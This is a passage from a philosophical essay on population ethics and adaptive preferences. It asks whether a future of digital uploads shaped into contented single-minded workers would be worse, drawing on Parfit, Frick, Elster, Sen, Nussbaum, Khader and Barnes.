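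On models like these, only the creation of new interests adds nothing, so it can still be good for existing people to go on living. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* contrasts continuing a life with thwarting existing interests, and lists a 1980 piece by Singer alongside Fehige's paper.

The debit model faces the objection that it counts almost every birth as a loss, since hardly anyone dies with every preference satisfied. Singer considered this problem in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), where he compared a universe without sentient life to one whose people have rich lives but cannot satisfy every desire. He was reluctant to accept that the universe without sentient life would be better, which suggests that something besides satisfying preferences has value.

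### Giving priority to preferences that already exist

One might instead treat existing preferences differently from preferences that someone proposes to create. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, starts from Richard Arneson's thought experiment about a pill. Arneson loves his spouse Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would replace all these desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, which in Arneson's original version are desires for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would be happier over his lifetime and would never want to reverse the change.

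St. Jules thinks that if Arneson prefers to keep his attachments, taking the pill would be worse for him. Satisfying the new desires the pill would give him can't outweigh the loss, because if he refuses it, nobody will ever have those desires. This is the idea behind preference-affecting views, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neither good nor bad in itself to create preferences and then satisfy them. These views resemble person-affecting views, with preferences in place of people.

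On these views, modification and replacement differ. If an upload edits out her love of music, her new contentment can't make up for the love she gave up, whereas replacement need not deprive anyone of anything they wanted. But if the workers drive the hobbyists out of existence by taking their resources, the hobbyists' frustrated preferences count, and the workers' satisfaction doesn't offset them. St. Jules sees killing people and replacing them as an extreme form of changing their attitudes.

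It is less clear that the upload's love of music still counts once it has gone. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. It seems best for him not to jump, however long he had wanted to. R. M. Hare would count only desires about what happens at the time of the desire, and by that rule the edited upload isn't missing anything. But we do respect some past desires, such as a dead person's wishes about their remains, and one explanation is that those desires didn't depend on the person continuing to have them. The edit harms the upload in this respect if she wanted never to become someone who didn't care about music, but not if she wanted music in her life only for as long as she cared about it.

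Preference-affecting views differ over which preferences matter. Some count only preferences that exist now, and others count only those that would exist whatever we chose. Both are too narrow, because they would permit creating workers who hated every minute of their work, as long as those workers' preferences depended on our choice. A view could avoid this by counting the frustration of created preferences against creating them, while still giving no credit for their satisfaction. But that scores newly created preferences the same way Fehige does, and so ranks the empty world higher.

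Another difficulty is that many good changes create new desires. A boy who finds books dull may come to love them because his teachers persist. St. Jules allows that children often misjudge their own good by overlooking attitudes they will have later. But the boy will love books only if somebody teaches him, so this doesn't explain why the lessons benefit him. St. Jules also considers combining preference-affecting reasons with totalist ones, so that a new set of desires would have to bring a large gain to justify losing the old set. He rejects this compromise because he thinks it would still impose too much on people. Others may find it the most plausible option, since it protects Arneson from the pill when the gain is small and still gives the boy's teachers some reason to persist.

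### Valuing the satisfaction or the thing preferred

All of these rules treat the satisfaction or frustration of preferences as what matters. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg distinguished two ways in which value could depend on preferences. On the satisfaction interpretation, what is valuable is the combination of someone wanting something and that thing being the case. On the object interpretation, what she wants is valuable because she wants it, but her wanting it is not part of what is valuable.

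The object interpretation is closer to how people see their own concerns. A woman who wants an old forest to survive cares about the forest. If she learned that a pill would make her equally pleased to see it cut down, she wouldn't accept taking the pill and cutting down the forest as a substitute for saving it. This interpretation also makes Kate's tree less puzzling. Before she takes the pill, nobody wants the tree to be red, so nobody has a reason to paint it or to make her want it painted.

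But on the object interpretation, we have to decide whose preferences give things their value. If we go by people's preferences today, the varied future is better because it contains more of what we care about. If we go by the workers' preferences, endless work is valuable and the varied future has too little of it. The satisfaction interpretation avoids this choice by counting everyone's preferences alike, but this also gives us a reason to create preferences just to satisfy them. The object interpretation removes that reason, but two populations may then disagree about which future is better without either being mistaken.

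### Cheap preferences and bare persons

If we want more satisfaction for its own sake, the most efficient way to get it is to create beings who want things that are easy to provide. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom include preferences that take few resources to satisfy among the features that could let digital minds get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. If the two invented futures use the same total resources, each worker uses a tenth as much as a person in the varied future and adds half as much satisfaction, so resources spent on workers yield five times as much satisfaction.

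The workers still use more resources than the minds an engineer could make. They need tasks and materials, whereas a mind that strongly wanted 7 to be a prime number would need only enough computing power to go on wanting it. Zinke notes that her preference adjustment machine, which makes people want whatever is already the case, would raise the total further if it also created new beings with preferences. An engineer who followed the total rule would therefore have a reason to replace the contented workers too. Selection would be unlikely to produce minds devoted to prime numbers, because they do no work that would support them. But by the same reasoning that ranks the worker future above the varied one, the worker future would also be a waste of resources.

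John Rawls objected to the attitude this reasoning requires. If overall satisfaction is the only aim, we must be what he called bare persons, "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and willing to give up our loyalties whenever this promises greater satisfaction. A man who would leave his wife for any more satisfying attachment does not seem to love her in the ordinary way. St. Jules, who quotes the passage, accepts that someone might be like this and gladly take Arneson's pill, but most people are not.

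The contented workers aren't bare persons either. They are so attached to their work that they would presumably refuse a pill that made them love music instead, even if it would make them more satisfied. Rawls's description better fits an engineer who regards every set of desires, including his own and the workers', as replaceable by one that would bring more satisfaction.

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2019), Dale Dorsey responds to the objection that preference theories make it just as good to change one's wants as to fulfil them. Suppose Ann has a banana but wants an apple. If a satisfied preference is good for her, she seems to have as much reason to start preferring the banana as to go and get the apple. Dorsey replies that this inference assumes too simple a link between what is good for a person and what she has reason to do. Both options may add equally to Ann's welfare,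 but it doesn't follow that she has equal reason to choose either. Her existing preferences give her a reason to pursue what she prefers. St. Jules cites Dorsey for the related thought that Arneson may owe it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour them.

A desire theorist who accepts this reply can keep her account of welfare and still think that the music-loving upload has good reason to refuse the edit. But she must also accept that it may sometimes be prudent for the upload to choose the life that is worse for the upload by the theory's own measure. St. Jules avoids that result by denying that the edited life would be better for the upload. Neither response applies to a worker whom an engineer creates from scratch, since she has no earlier attachments to honour.

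## Person-affecting views and descendants who would not otherwise exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A worker whom an engineer creates from scratch has no earlier life to compare with the one she gets, and if she had never been created, she would not have existed to miss anything. If the existence of such contented workers makes nobody worse off, holders of this view have no grounds for calling the workers' future worse than the alternatives, however bleak it looks to us.

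### Making people happy and making happy people

Parfit (2017) describes two strong forms of the person-affecting view in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. On the narrow telic principle, one outcome can't be worse than another if it is worse for no one. On the narrow deontic principle, an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* stresses that a careful version of the view gives only a necessary condition for a future to be worse, and no condition for a future to be better.

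The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the attitude behind these principles by saying he was "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in *Utilitarianism and Interests*). Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, illustrated the difference with an imaginary country called Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will go up, but no existing Fervian will be happier. Narveson thought people make the same mistake when they say that having a happy baby increases general happiness, since the baby didn't exist before and so hasn't become happier.

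If selection gradually filled the world with contented workers, average satisfaction might climb for centuries in the same way, without anybody becoming more satisfied.

### The non-identity argument

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, points out that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would not have been you. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they change who exists. He imagines a community that uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. But the people who live in the worse period would never have existed under a policy of conservation, and their lives are worth living, so the choice is not worse for them.

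The same reasoning seems to cover the contented workers. Suppose a government could have steered selection, perhaps by limiting how many copies an upload may make, and that this would have led to a future of people with wider interests. Someone who defends the worker future could argue as follows:

1. One future is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. A future is worse for someone only if the other future would have been better for her.
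3. If the government had steered selection, the contented workers would never have existed.
4. Never existing would not have been better for them, since their lives are worth living.
5. Nobody else would have been better off in the steered future.
6. So the worker future is no worse than the steered future.

Premise 3 needs more care for digital minds than for humans. Parfit says his problem arises from superficial facts about human reproduction, but a brain scan has no date of conception, and an engineer could run it this year or in a hundred years. The premise is safe if steering changes which people make copies of themselves, because most of the workers' scans would then never run. It is less safe if the engineer would run the same scan in both futures and adjust its desires in only one. The same individual might then exist in both, and she could be worse off as a worker.

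Premise 5 is probably false for any real transition. Hobbyists who lose their resources to the workers would have been better off if the government had stepped in. The argument works best for a period so late that no one alive then would have existed if the future had been steered, and only if we ignore how the world got there.

Even then, the argument gives us no reason to prefer the worker future and does not show that it is good in any sense. The people in the steered future would not have existed otherwise either, so the same reasoning implies that their future is no worse than the workers'. That reasoning would also apply if the workers' lives were barely worth living.

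Parfit thought that the resource case refutes the narrow telic principle, because such a large fall in the quality of life must count against the policy. For cases in which the same number of people would live either way, he proposed that the worse outcome is the one whose inhabitants have the lower quality of life. A future can then be worse even if no one is worse off in it. Rejecting the narrow principle therefore makes it possible to criticise the worker future, but we still need a theory of welfare to determine whose quality of life is lower. If a life goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants, the people with wider interests may be worse off.

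### Can existence benefit someone?

In his 2017 article, Parfit preferred to explain such cases with a wide person-affecting principle. This principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if different people would exist in each. The principle requires that we can benefit someone by causing her to exist, which Parfit, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, calls an existential benefit.

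The usual objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than she would otherwise have been, and if she had never existed, she would not have been in any condition. Parfit replies that something can be good for a person without being better for her than an alternative. If we caused Sam to exist and suffer for fifty years, this would be bad for Sam, even though Sam would not otherwise have existed to enjoy being spared. Parfit thinks that anyone who accepts this about terrible lives must also accept that existence can be good for people whose lives go well.

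If that is right, the contented workers benefit from existing, provided their lives are good for them. But under the wide principle, it also matters whether others would have benefited more. On a desire theory that scores each life by the proportion of the person's desires that are satisfied, nobody could benefit more than a worker who gets everything she wants. On an objective-list theory, one of Bostrom's eudaemonic agents gains friendship and knowledge by existing, while a worker gains neither. The wide principle applies to every pair of futures, unlike the narrow one, but we can't use it to rank these two until we decide between the desire theory and the objective-list theory.

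It also leaves the problem of numbers, because ten million small existential benefits might add up to more than one million large ones. Parfit at first rejected wide principles because they seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, but he later came to believe that one version would help us avoid it.

### The asymmetry and conditional reasons

Many people find both principles too extreme. They think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be full of suffering, but they don't think anyone has to have a child just because the child would be happy. Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014) defends this combination, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. On this view, there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but the fact that a life would be worth living is not by itself a moral reason to create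 it.

It is hard to get this result just by restricting whose welfare counts. Suppose we count only the people who will actually exist, and must create either J, who will suffer for 25 years, or K, who will suffer for 50. If we create J, only J's suffering counts, so we should have created K, and the reverse holds if we create K. Frick objects that on this view whatever we do is wrong and the alternative would have been right, although creating J is plainly the lesser evil.

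Frick himself proposes that our reasons to give someone a good life are conditional on her existence, because people's welfare matters only because people matter. He compares creating people with making promises, as Narveson had done more briefly. Once I have promised to walk your dog, I have a reason to walk it. Being able to keep such a promise gives me no reason to make it, but knowing that I would break it gives me a reason not to make it.

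According to Frick, I have a moral reason to ensure that, if I create someone, her life is at least worth living. The reason applies to the whole conditional. If it arose only after I had created her, it could not be a reason not to create her. I can comply by giving her a good life or by creating nobody. If her life would be wretched whatever I did, I can comply only by not creating her. If her life would be happy, I comply equally well by creating her or by having no child.

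Frick adds that if I am going to create one of two people whose lives would both be worth living, I have a reason to create the one whose life would go better. This reason is only contrastive, meaning that it favours creating one person over the other without favouring either over creating nobody.

On Frick's account, nobody has a moral reason to fill an empty galaxy with workers for their own sake, however content they would be. Fehige's antifrustrationism implies the same, but unlike Fehige, Frick doesn't count every unmet desire against creating a life that is worth living overall. If the engineer is going to create someone anyway, Frick thinks he should choose the mind with the better life. Frick deliberately takes no side between theories of welfare, so we can't tell from his account whether that is the worker or the eudaemonic agent. The requirement to choose the better life also compares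 one new person with one other, so by itself it can't rank ten million workers against one million people with wider interests.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones, though they have reservations. A forum post, *Against Conditional Beneficence*, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to promote valuable states with reasons that concern the people themselves. This matters because someone who accepts Parfit's wide principle can want to create happy people for their own sake, without treating them as containers for happiness.

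Frick argues that if we don't create a happy person, there is nobody whose lack of happiness we have reason to care about. But if we don't create a miserable person, there is also nobody who benefits from being spared, so to explain why we shouldn't create her, Frick has to consider the world in which she exists and suffers. A critic can equally consider the world in which the happy person exists and, as Parfit says, has reason to be grateful. I think the promise analogy helps Frick only if we already believe that a good life meets a demand that arose when we created the person and adds nothing further.

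In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer gives happiness a little more weight. He thinks the suffering in a life can make it wrong to create that life, and that happiness can make creating it permissible but never obligatory. This would explain why it can be acceptable to create a contented worker who will occasionally be in pain, even if nobody is ever obliged to.

### Complaints that nobody voices

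The workers don't complain, but a person can have a complaint without voicing it. Parfit mentions the claim that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone. This claim is less strict than the narrow deontic principle, because it allows that we might wrong people without making them worse off.

Parfit (1984) doubts that we can explain non-identity cases by appealing to rights. He recalls a middle-aged man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and their early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If we told him that she had violated his right to a good start in life, he could reply that he waived the right. Parfit allows that an appeal to rights might keep some force for a whole generation, since not everyone in it would react as this man did, but the contented workers would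 all react as he did.

Whether a silent worker still has a complaint depends on the theory of welfare. Under hedonism, she has none if her contentment is real. Under a desire theory, she has one if she wanted to produce something and her owner has secretly disconnected the production line. An objective-list theorist can say that her life lacks important goods even though she doesn't miss them. But if her life is still worth living on balance, she can't object that being created was bad for her. She might object to how she is treated afterwards. If her owner could give her an interest in other people without replacing her but doesn't, then under an objective-list theory he withholds a benefit from someone who already exists.

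Another pair of Parfit's cases helps to distinguish the worker's own complaint about being created from other objections to creating him. Any child Sarah conceives will live only to forty. Clare would also have such a child if she conceived now, but if she waited two months she would have a different child who would live to eighty. Most people think that Clare would act wrongly by conceiving now, but that Sarah would not. Yet Clare would treat her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, so the objection to Clare can't be about what she does to that child. The same reasoning applies to two engineers, one who can build only contented workers and one who could just as easily build eudaemonic agents but chooses to build workers. If we object only to the second engineer, we are not objecting on behalf of the workers he builds.

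### An upload edited step by step

The case is different if the workers come about by modification. Suppose an upload has ten interests, of which seven, including her work, are going well. To stay employable, she edits out the other nine one at a time, until only work appeals to her. She existed before the first edit and would also have existed if the government had steered selection, so she can be worse off in one future than in the other. Her loss therefore counts even under the narrow principle.

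It matters what would have happened to her without the edits. If she would have run out of money and vanished, each edit may have been her best choice. Her complaint would then be about the competition that left her no better one.

It also matters whether she survives. If a person continues as long as each stage of her life is closely connected to the next, she probably does, since each edit preserves her memories and much of her character. If survival requires that she still care about roughly the same things, the original upload no longer exists by the end, although no single edit clearly ended her. The edits could still have harmed her. Parfit (2017) suggests that we harm people by killing them when and because the rest of their lives would have been good for them. The original upload would then have lost her future, and the worker at the end would be a new individual with no complaint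 of her own.

If she does survive, we still have to decide which preferences to use. By her original preferences, she has gone from seven fulfilled interests to one. By her final preferences, which concern only her work, she has lost nothing, because her work was already going well before the edits. Judging each edit separately could hide the loss, because she could approve every one and still end up with a life she would have refused at the start. She might first remove the three frustrated interests, which she would be glad to lose, and each further edit would leave her with fewer interests on which to base an objection to the next.

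The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses everyday cases of this problem, such as adopting a child or emigrating, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021). He proposes thinking of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The present self makes the decision but should give some weight to the future selves who will live with it, and perhaps also to past selves who made sacrifices. He admits that this doesn't settle how much weight each self deserves.

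For the upload, this rules out using only her final preferences, but it doesn't clearly forbid the edits. If every later year counts equally, enough years as a contented worker would outweigh the preferences of the music lover she once was, so the edits would seem easier to justify the longer they lasted. But the music lover gave up music so that her later selves could keep their job. If they owe her something for that, they might have a reason to restore her interests once doing so no longer puts the job at risk, even though only work appeals to them.

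Other theories of welfare do not require a choice between a person's earlier and later preferences. An objective list theorist will say that she is worse off without her friends whichever preferences we use, and a hedonist will consider only how she feels.

Parfit would resist the idea that modification is worse than replacement simply because it has an identifiable victim. He imagines two medical programmes, each of which would lead to 1,000 healthy births a year instead of 1,000 births with a disability. One would treat women during pregnancy, so the same children would be born without the disability. The other would advise women to delay conception, so different children would be born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. By the same reasoning, it would be just as important to ensure that 1,000 new minds have rich lives as to give 1,000 existing minds equally rich ones. But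 unlike the children in his example, the upload loses something it already cares about, and that loss can be an extra reason to prevent modification.

### What people alive now want from the future

People alive today exist whichever future follows, so their interests count even on the narrow principle. Barnett found giving them priority compelling. Many of them want friendship and music to outlast them, and some have children who might become poor competing with the workers. Narveson, too, thought a child's effects on other people could be a reason for or against having it.

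These interests give us the strongest reasons to care about the coming decades, when living people could lose their income or their lives. They give us weaker reasons to care about the distant future. A person who dies in 2080 will never learn whether anyone still plays music in the year 5000, and on several of the desire theories that Heathwood surveys, the answer makes no difference to how well her life went. Parfit thinks we can wrong people after they are dead, so perhaps we owe the dead some respect for their hopes. But it is hard to believe that this duty could outweigh the interests of everyone who lives later.

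People may also value what they pass on for reasons that have little to do with their own welfare. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes two. If we want to conserve humanity as something valuable that already exists, we will care how far our successors resemble us. If we care more about which values govern the future, we can accept very strange descendants as long as they became strange for good reasons, so we have to ask whether we could endorse the changes that led to them. Neither reason favors the contented workers, who differ greatly from us and whose values spread because the workers were productive, which is no reason to think those values better than ours. But Mogensen also notes that our values are no doubt badly mistaken in some ways, so our refusal to endorse a change doesn't prove that it was for the worse.

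The interests of living people could also favour the worker future, if enough of them expected to profit from the workers' labour. Parfit's 2017 article opens with a more extreme case. Everyone alive discovers how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. They all choose the long lives, and human history ends with them. If only their interests mattered, this might be an excellent outcome. Parfit thought it would probably be much worse than letting history continue, because of the good lives that later people could have had. To apply his reasoning to a future of contented workers, we would have to know how good the workers' lives are for them, and we can't learn that from the wishes of people alive today.

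## What makes a preference adaptive

The most direct way to find out how good someone's life is for her is to ask her. The contented workers would say their lives are good, so anyone who disagrees needs a reason to doubt their answer. Writers on poverty and oppression have looked for such a reason in adaptive preferences, which are preferences fitted to the options a being has, often because better ones were closed to it. Their cases all concern human beings. We should not be reassured when an underfed woman says she has enough to eat, but doubting such reports can also lead us to dismiss people who understand their own lives perfectly well.

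### Elster and the fox

In the fable, a fox who can't reach a bunch of ripe grapes declares that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster thought this raised a problem for utilitarians. In *Sour Grapes* (1982), he asked why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the criterion of justice when those wants may come from a process that "preempts the choice". A utilitarian deciding who gets the grapes could shut the fox out of the vineyard without any loss of welfare, because he says he doesn't want any. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced that he can't have them, and it is hard to justify excluding him by citing a preference that his exclusion produced. Elster meant this question to apply to every version of utilitarianism, whether it judges single acts or general rules, and whether it adds up welfare or averages it.

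In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses a similar difficulty with freedom. If people are free whenever they can do what they want, a prisoner could free himself by losing the wish to leave his cell.

Elster did not object to every preference that changes with a person's options. For example, he distinguished adaptive preferences from those that change through learning. Someone who grew up on a farm may move to a city only because there is no work at home, and come to prefer the city after a few years. If she has learned what city life has to offer, she will probably still prefer it when a job comes up in her village. If she has only adjusted to having no alternative, her old preference is likely to return as soon as she can act on it. Elster treated this tendency to reverse as a mark of an adaptive preference.

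He also contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which a person deliberately works on her own desires. The Stoics trained themselves to want only what was in their power, and Elster accepted that someone could gain freedom by embracing what she can't avoid. The fox could simply have stopped wanting the grapes, but he goes further and comes to dislike them. Elster opens his book chapter with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes. The fox also doesn't notice what he is doing. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's process as an unconscious reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the painful tension of wanting something one can't have.

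Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks critics of adaptive preferences have treated several different changes as one. Suppose a clerk wants a promotion her employer will never give her. She might come to believe that ambition is wrong, and resist a desire she still has. She might decide that nothing she wants matters to anyone, herself included, and become passive. She might convince herself that the senior job is a bad one, as the fox did with the grapes. Or she might still want it underneath, but scorn it so much that she thinks only of its defects. Breakey suspects that Elster mostly had this last pattern in mind, since scorn easily goes too far and also disappears quickly once the job is on offer.

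But the clerk might also just stop wanting the promotion, because wanting it makes her miserable. Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and defends it. It spares her disappointment, anxiety and the discomfort of the craving, and it frees her to pursue things she can get. It requires no false belief, because she can still think the senior job is a good one. She can also bring the change about herself without anything as strenuous as Stoic training, as people do when they tell themselves to grow up or burn an old lover's photographs.

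Breakey notes that people don't seem able to adapt in this way to having no control over their lives. They fall into helplessness instead, which may be a sign that some control is a human need, not just a want.

### Sen on contentment under deprivation

While Elster was interested in what goes wrong in the fox's mind, the economist Amartya Sen was more interested in what other people miss when they take contentment at face value. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) observed that people who have always been deprived may be used to inequality, see no prospect of change and accept the established order as legitimate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because this saves them from constant frustration. As a result, a measure of happiness or fulfilled desire will understate how badly off they are. Sen insisted that people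 who are underfed or overworked are still deeply deprived, even if they score well on such a measure.

Sen was answering writers who doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied in some traditional societies. If an interviewer asked a typical rural Indian woman about her own welfare, they said, she would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing. Sen agreed that this was a real problem of perception, but he thought it helped explain how inequality lasts. Unequal orders often survive by "making allies out of the deprived", so a lack of protest is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. He also held that illness and undernourishment are bad for a person whether or not she has any view of her own welfare. He proposed judging how people fare by what they are able to do or be, such as being well nourished, reading and writing, or appearing in public without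 shame.

Sen also distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, meaning her success in pursuing whatever goals she has. A mother who gives most of her food to her children may achieve what she wants and still be malnourished. Her choice may deserve respect, but it doesn't show that she is well.

Some of Sen's evidence doesn't depend on people's own reports. Women tend to outlive men when both receive similar food and medical care. In the 1980s, Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while India had about 93. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women at the average African ratio of 102. These figures are evidence that some Indian women were dying because of their place in the household, even if many were content with it.

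Elsewhere he used a health survey to show how far people's reports can differ from their actual condition. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried it out in 1944 in Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent".

The widows are very unlikely to have really been so much healthier, given how little many Indian families spent on a widow's food and medicine. Age could explain some of the gap, since girls often married much older men and widows rarely remarried, so many of the widows may have been young. But age can't easily explain why not one widow called her health indifferent, as one might expect a tired and underfed person to do. The same problem affects comparisons between Indian states. People in Kerala live longer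 than people in Bihar but report more illness, probably because they see doctors more often and expect better health.

Such surveys record what people are willing to say about their health, and we need examinations or death rates to find out how healthy they are. They are even weaker evidence of people's preferences. A widow who said she was well may have thought her aches were normal for a woman in her position, yet still have wanted very much to be rid of them. In that case, her idea of good health had adapted but her desires hadn't, and a desire theorist could still say that her pain frustrated them.

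### Nussbaum, Khader and the wish to fly

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach, objected that Elster's account doesn't distinguish harmful adaptations from harmless ones. Many children wish they could fly, then give up the wish, mostly without deliberate effort, because they can't fulfil it. Nussbaum thinks they are better off for giving it up. If adaptive preferences were objectionable because of how they form, the children's change of preference would be objectionable too. She concluded that we need an independent view of what people ought to be able to do and be, and proposed a list of central capabilities to provide one.

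Elster could reply that the child has only learned a fact about human bodies. But his account has trouble with other cases too. The fox wanted the grapes before he decided they were sour, whereas a girl who has never met a woman who can read may never have wanted to learn. She hasn't turned against anything or deceived herself. On Nussbaum's view, her indifference is still a reason for concern, because being able to read matters in nearly every human life.

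This approach gives a good deal of power to whoever draws up the list. An aid worker who knows what is good for people might treat every disagreement as a symptom of oppression. Serene Khader tried to guard against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), where she set out three conditions for an adaptive preference of the kind that should worry us:

1. The preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
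2. She formed it under conditions that were not conducive to basic flourishing.
3. We believe she might be persuaded to change it if she examined her reasons and lived in conditions more conducive to flourishing.

The first condition excludes the child's acceptance that she can't fly, because nobody needs to fly in order to flourish. The second excludes a monk from a comfortable family who fasts for religious reasons, even if it damages his health. The third excludes a person who would keep her preference after thinking it over in better circumstances, and it gives the aid worker a reason to talk with a woman before overruling her. Khader means only a basic level of flourishing, so that people with quite different ideals might agree on it.

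Khader also warned against assuming that women who accept bad treatment must think little of themselves. According to Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), she points out that these women often compare themselves with others in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth. A woman may see no point in schooling because it wouldn't lead to any job open to her, and an outsider who attributes her view to low self-esteem has misunderstood her.

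### Process tests and content tests

These accounts use two kinds of test. A process test discounts a preference because of how it came about, and a content test discounts it because of what is preferred. Elster uses a process test, since he does not appeal to an objective notion of well-being. Nussbaum uses a content test, and Khader combines the two.

A desire theorist about welfare can accept a process test for adaptive preferences and still hold that people's good depends on what they want, because the theorist can say that some wants aren't really people's own. A content test is harder for a desire theorist to accept, because saying that people shouldn't be satisfied with too little food, education or company implies that these things are good for them even if they don't want them, which is what objective-list theorists believe.

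Ben Colburn has proposed a more precise process test. On his account, a preference is troubling if it depends on an influence that works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, and he could hardly go on thinking so if he admitted this to himself. But a Stoic who has trained herself not to want fame can know why she lost the desire without regaining it. The test explains why Elster was right to treat character planning differently.

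Donald Bruckner has defended many of the preferences that Elster distrusted. According to Breakey, Bruckner thinks that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. She need not have acquired it autonomously, as long as she could "autonomously retain" it. Like a process test, this leaves the question of what is worth wanting to her, but it isn't quite a process test, because her history doesn't settle whether the preference is rational.

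Breakey's example of Amy shows why we might prefer Bruckner's test. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of her parents, and loves the game. Although her love of tennis has a bad history, stopping her from playing would harm her, and telling her that the preference is inauthentic would do little to console her.

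The tests give different results when we apply them to a woman who eats less than her brothers and says she is content with her share. Suppose she believes she has a naturally small appetite, and believes it only because her family has always served her last. If she realised this, she would probably start to wonder whether she was hungry. Her preference then fails Colburn's test, and it probably fails Bruckner's too, since careful reflection would raise the same doubt.

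Now suppose she knows exactly why she gets less. Her parents feed their sons first because they expect the sons to support them in old age, and she thinks a good daughter should accept this. Her preference passes Colburn's test because nothing about her situation is hidden from her. It may also pass Bruckner's, because she would reflect on it using the values she grew up with, even though she is just as undernourished as before.

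We could require more reflection, but it is hard to say how much is enough. Almost any settled preference would survive a few minutes' thought, and almost nobody's would pass if the person had to know every alternative in detail. We could ask what she would think after a year in a household that shared food equally, but that is close to Khader's third condition, and she might still put her brothers first.

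A content test explains more directly what is wrong, because her diet is bad for her whatever she thinks of it. But a desire theorist can reply that the woman presumably wants to be strong, avoid illness and live to see her children grow up, and that too little food will frustrate all of these desires. Unlike the contented workers, she wants many other things, so we can call her situation bad for her without discounting her preference about food. By Breakey's distinction between changes, she is resigned if she still wants more food but believes that her wants don't count. Her unsatisfied hunger then counts against her welfare on any desire theory.

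### Disability and the risk of begging the question

Take a man who lost the use of his legs in an accident at 25. At 40 he says that his life is good and that he wouldn't much care to have his old one back. Many people without a disability would suspect that he has merely adapted.

If he used to love climbing and gave it up for swimming and music because he could no longer climb, he can admit this and remain enthusiastic, so his preference passes Colburn's test. It would fail if he thought climbing had always been a stupid hobby only because, without realising it, he couldn't bear to miss it. He also does well on Bruckner's test, since fifteen years with a disability have probably given him more occasion than most people have to reflect on what he values. Neither test gives us a reason to dismiss his preference just because he is disabled.

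There is also evidence that many people with severe disabilities are satisfied with their lives. Locked-in syndrome leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able to communicate only by moving the eyes. Bruno and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients*, sent a questionnaire to 168 members of the French association for people with the condition. Of the 91 replies, 65 included usable answers about quality of life. Respondents rated their well-being against the best and worst periods of their lives before the syndrome. Forty-seven said they were happy and 18 unhappy, and those who had lived with the syndrome for longer were more likely to be happy.

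This is far from a random sample. Fewer than four in ten of the people the researchers contacted gave usable answers, and the most unhappy may have been less willing to reply or to join an association. Other unhappy patients may have died, which could partly explain why the long-term patients were happier. Many also needed help to answer, and some may have been reluctant to sound miserable in front of the person helping them. Still, most outsiders would probably expect almost nobody in this condition to be happy, and it is hard to attribute all 47 reports of happiness to these biases.

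The link with time suggests that many patients did adapt, but it doesn't show whether their reports are mistaken. They may be deceiving themselves, or they may have found that conversation, family and reading matter more to them than moving about.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that calling such preferences adaptive can beg the question. Suppose a critic says that disability makes life worse, and a disabled person replies that it hasn't made hers worse. If the critic answers that she has only adapted to a bad situation, he assumes what her testimony was supposed to be evidence about. A prejudiced person could use the same argument to dismiss a gay man who values being gay, by saying that he has only adapted to a misfortune. We would reject that argument because we don't think being gay is a misfortune, even though an unjust society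 can make gay people's lives harder.

Barnes's argument is a problem mainly for content tests. Under Khader's first condition, for example, we must decide whether valuing life with a disability is inconsistent with basic flourishing. If we decide this by imagining how we would feel in a wheelchair, the result only reflects our own opinion. Pointing out that the disabled man has fewer options does not solve the problem, since all humans lack the option of flying and few people think we are badly off for that reason.

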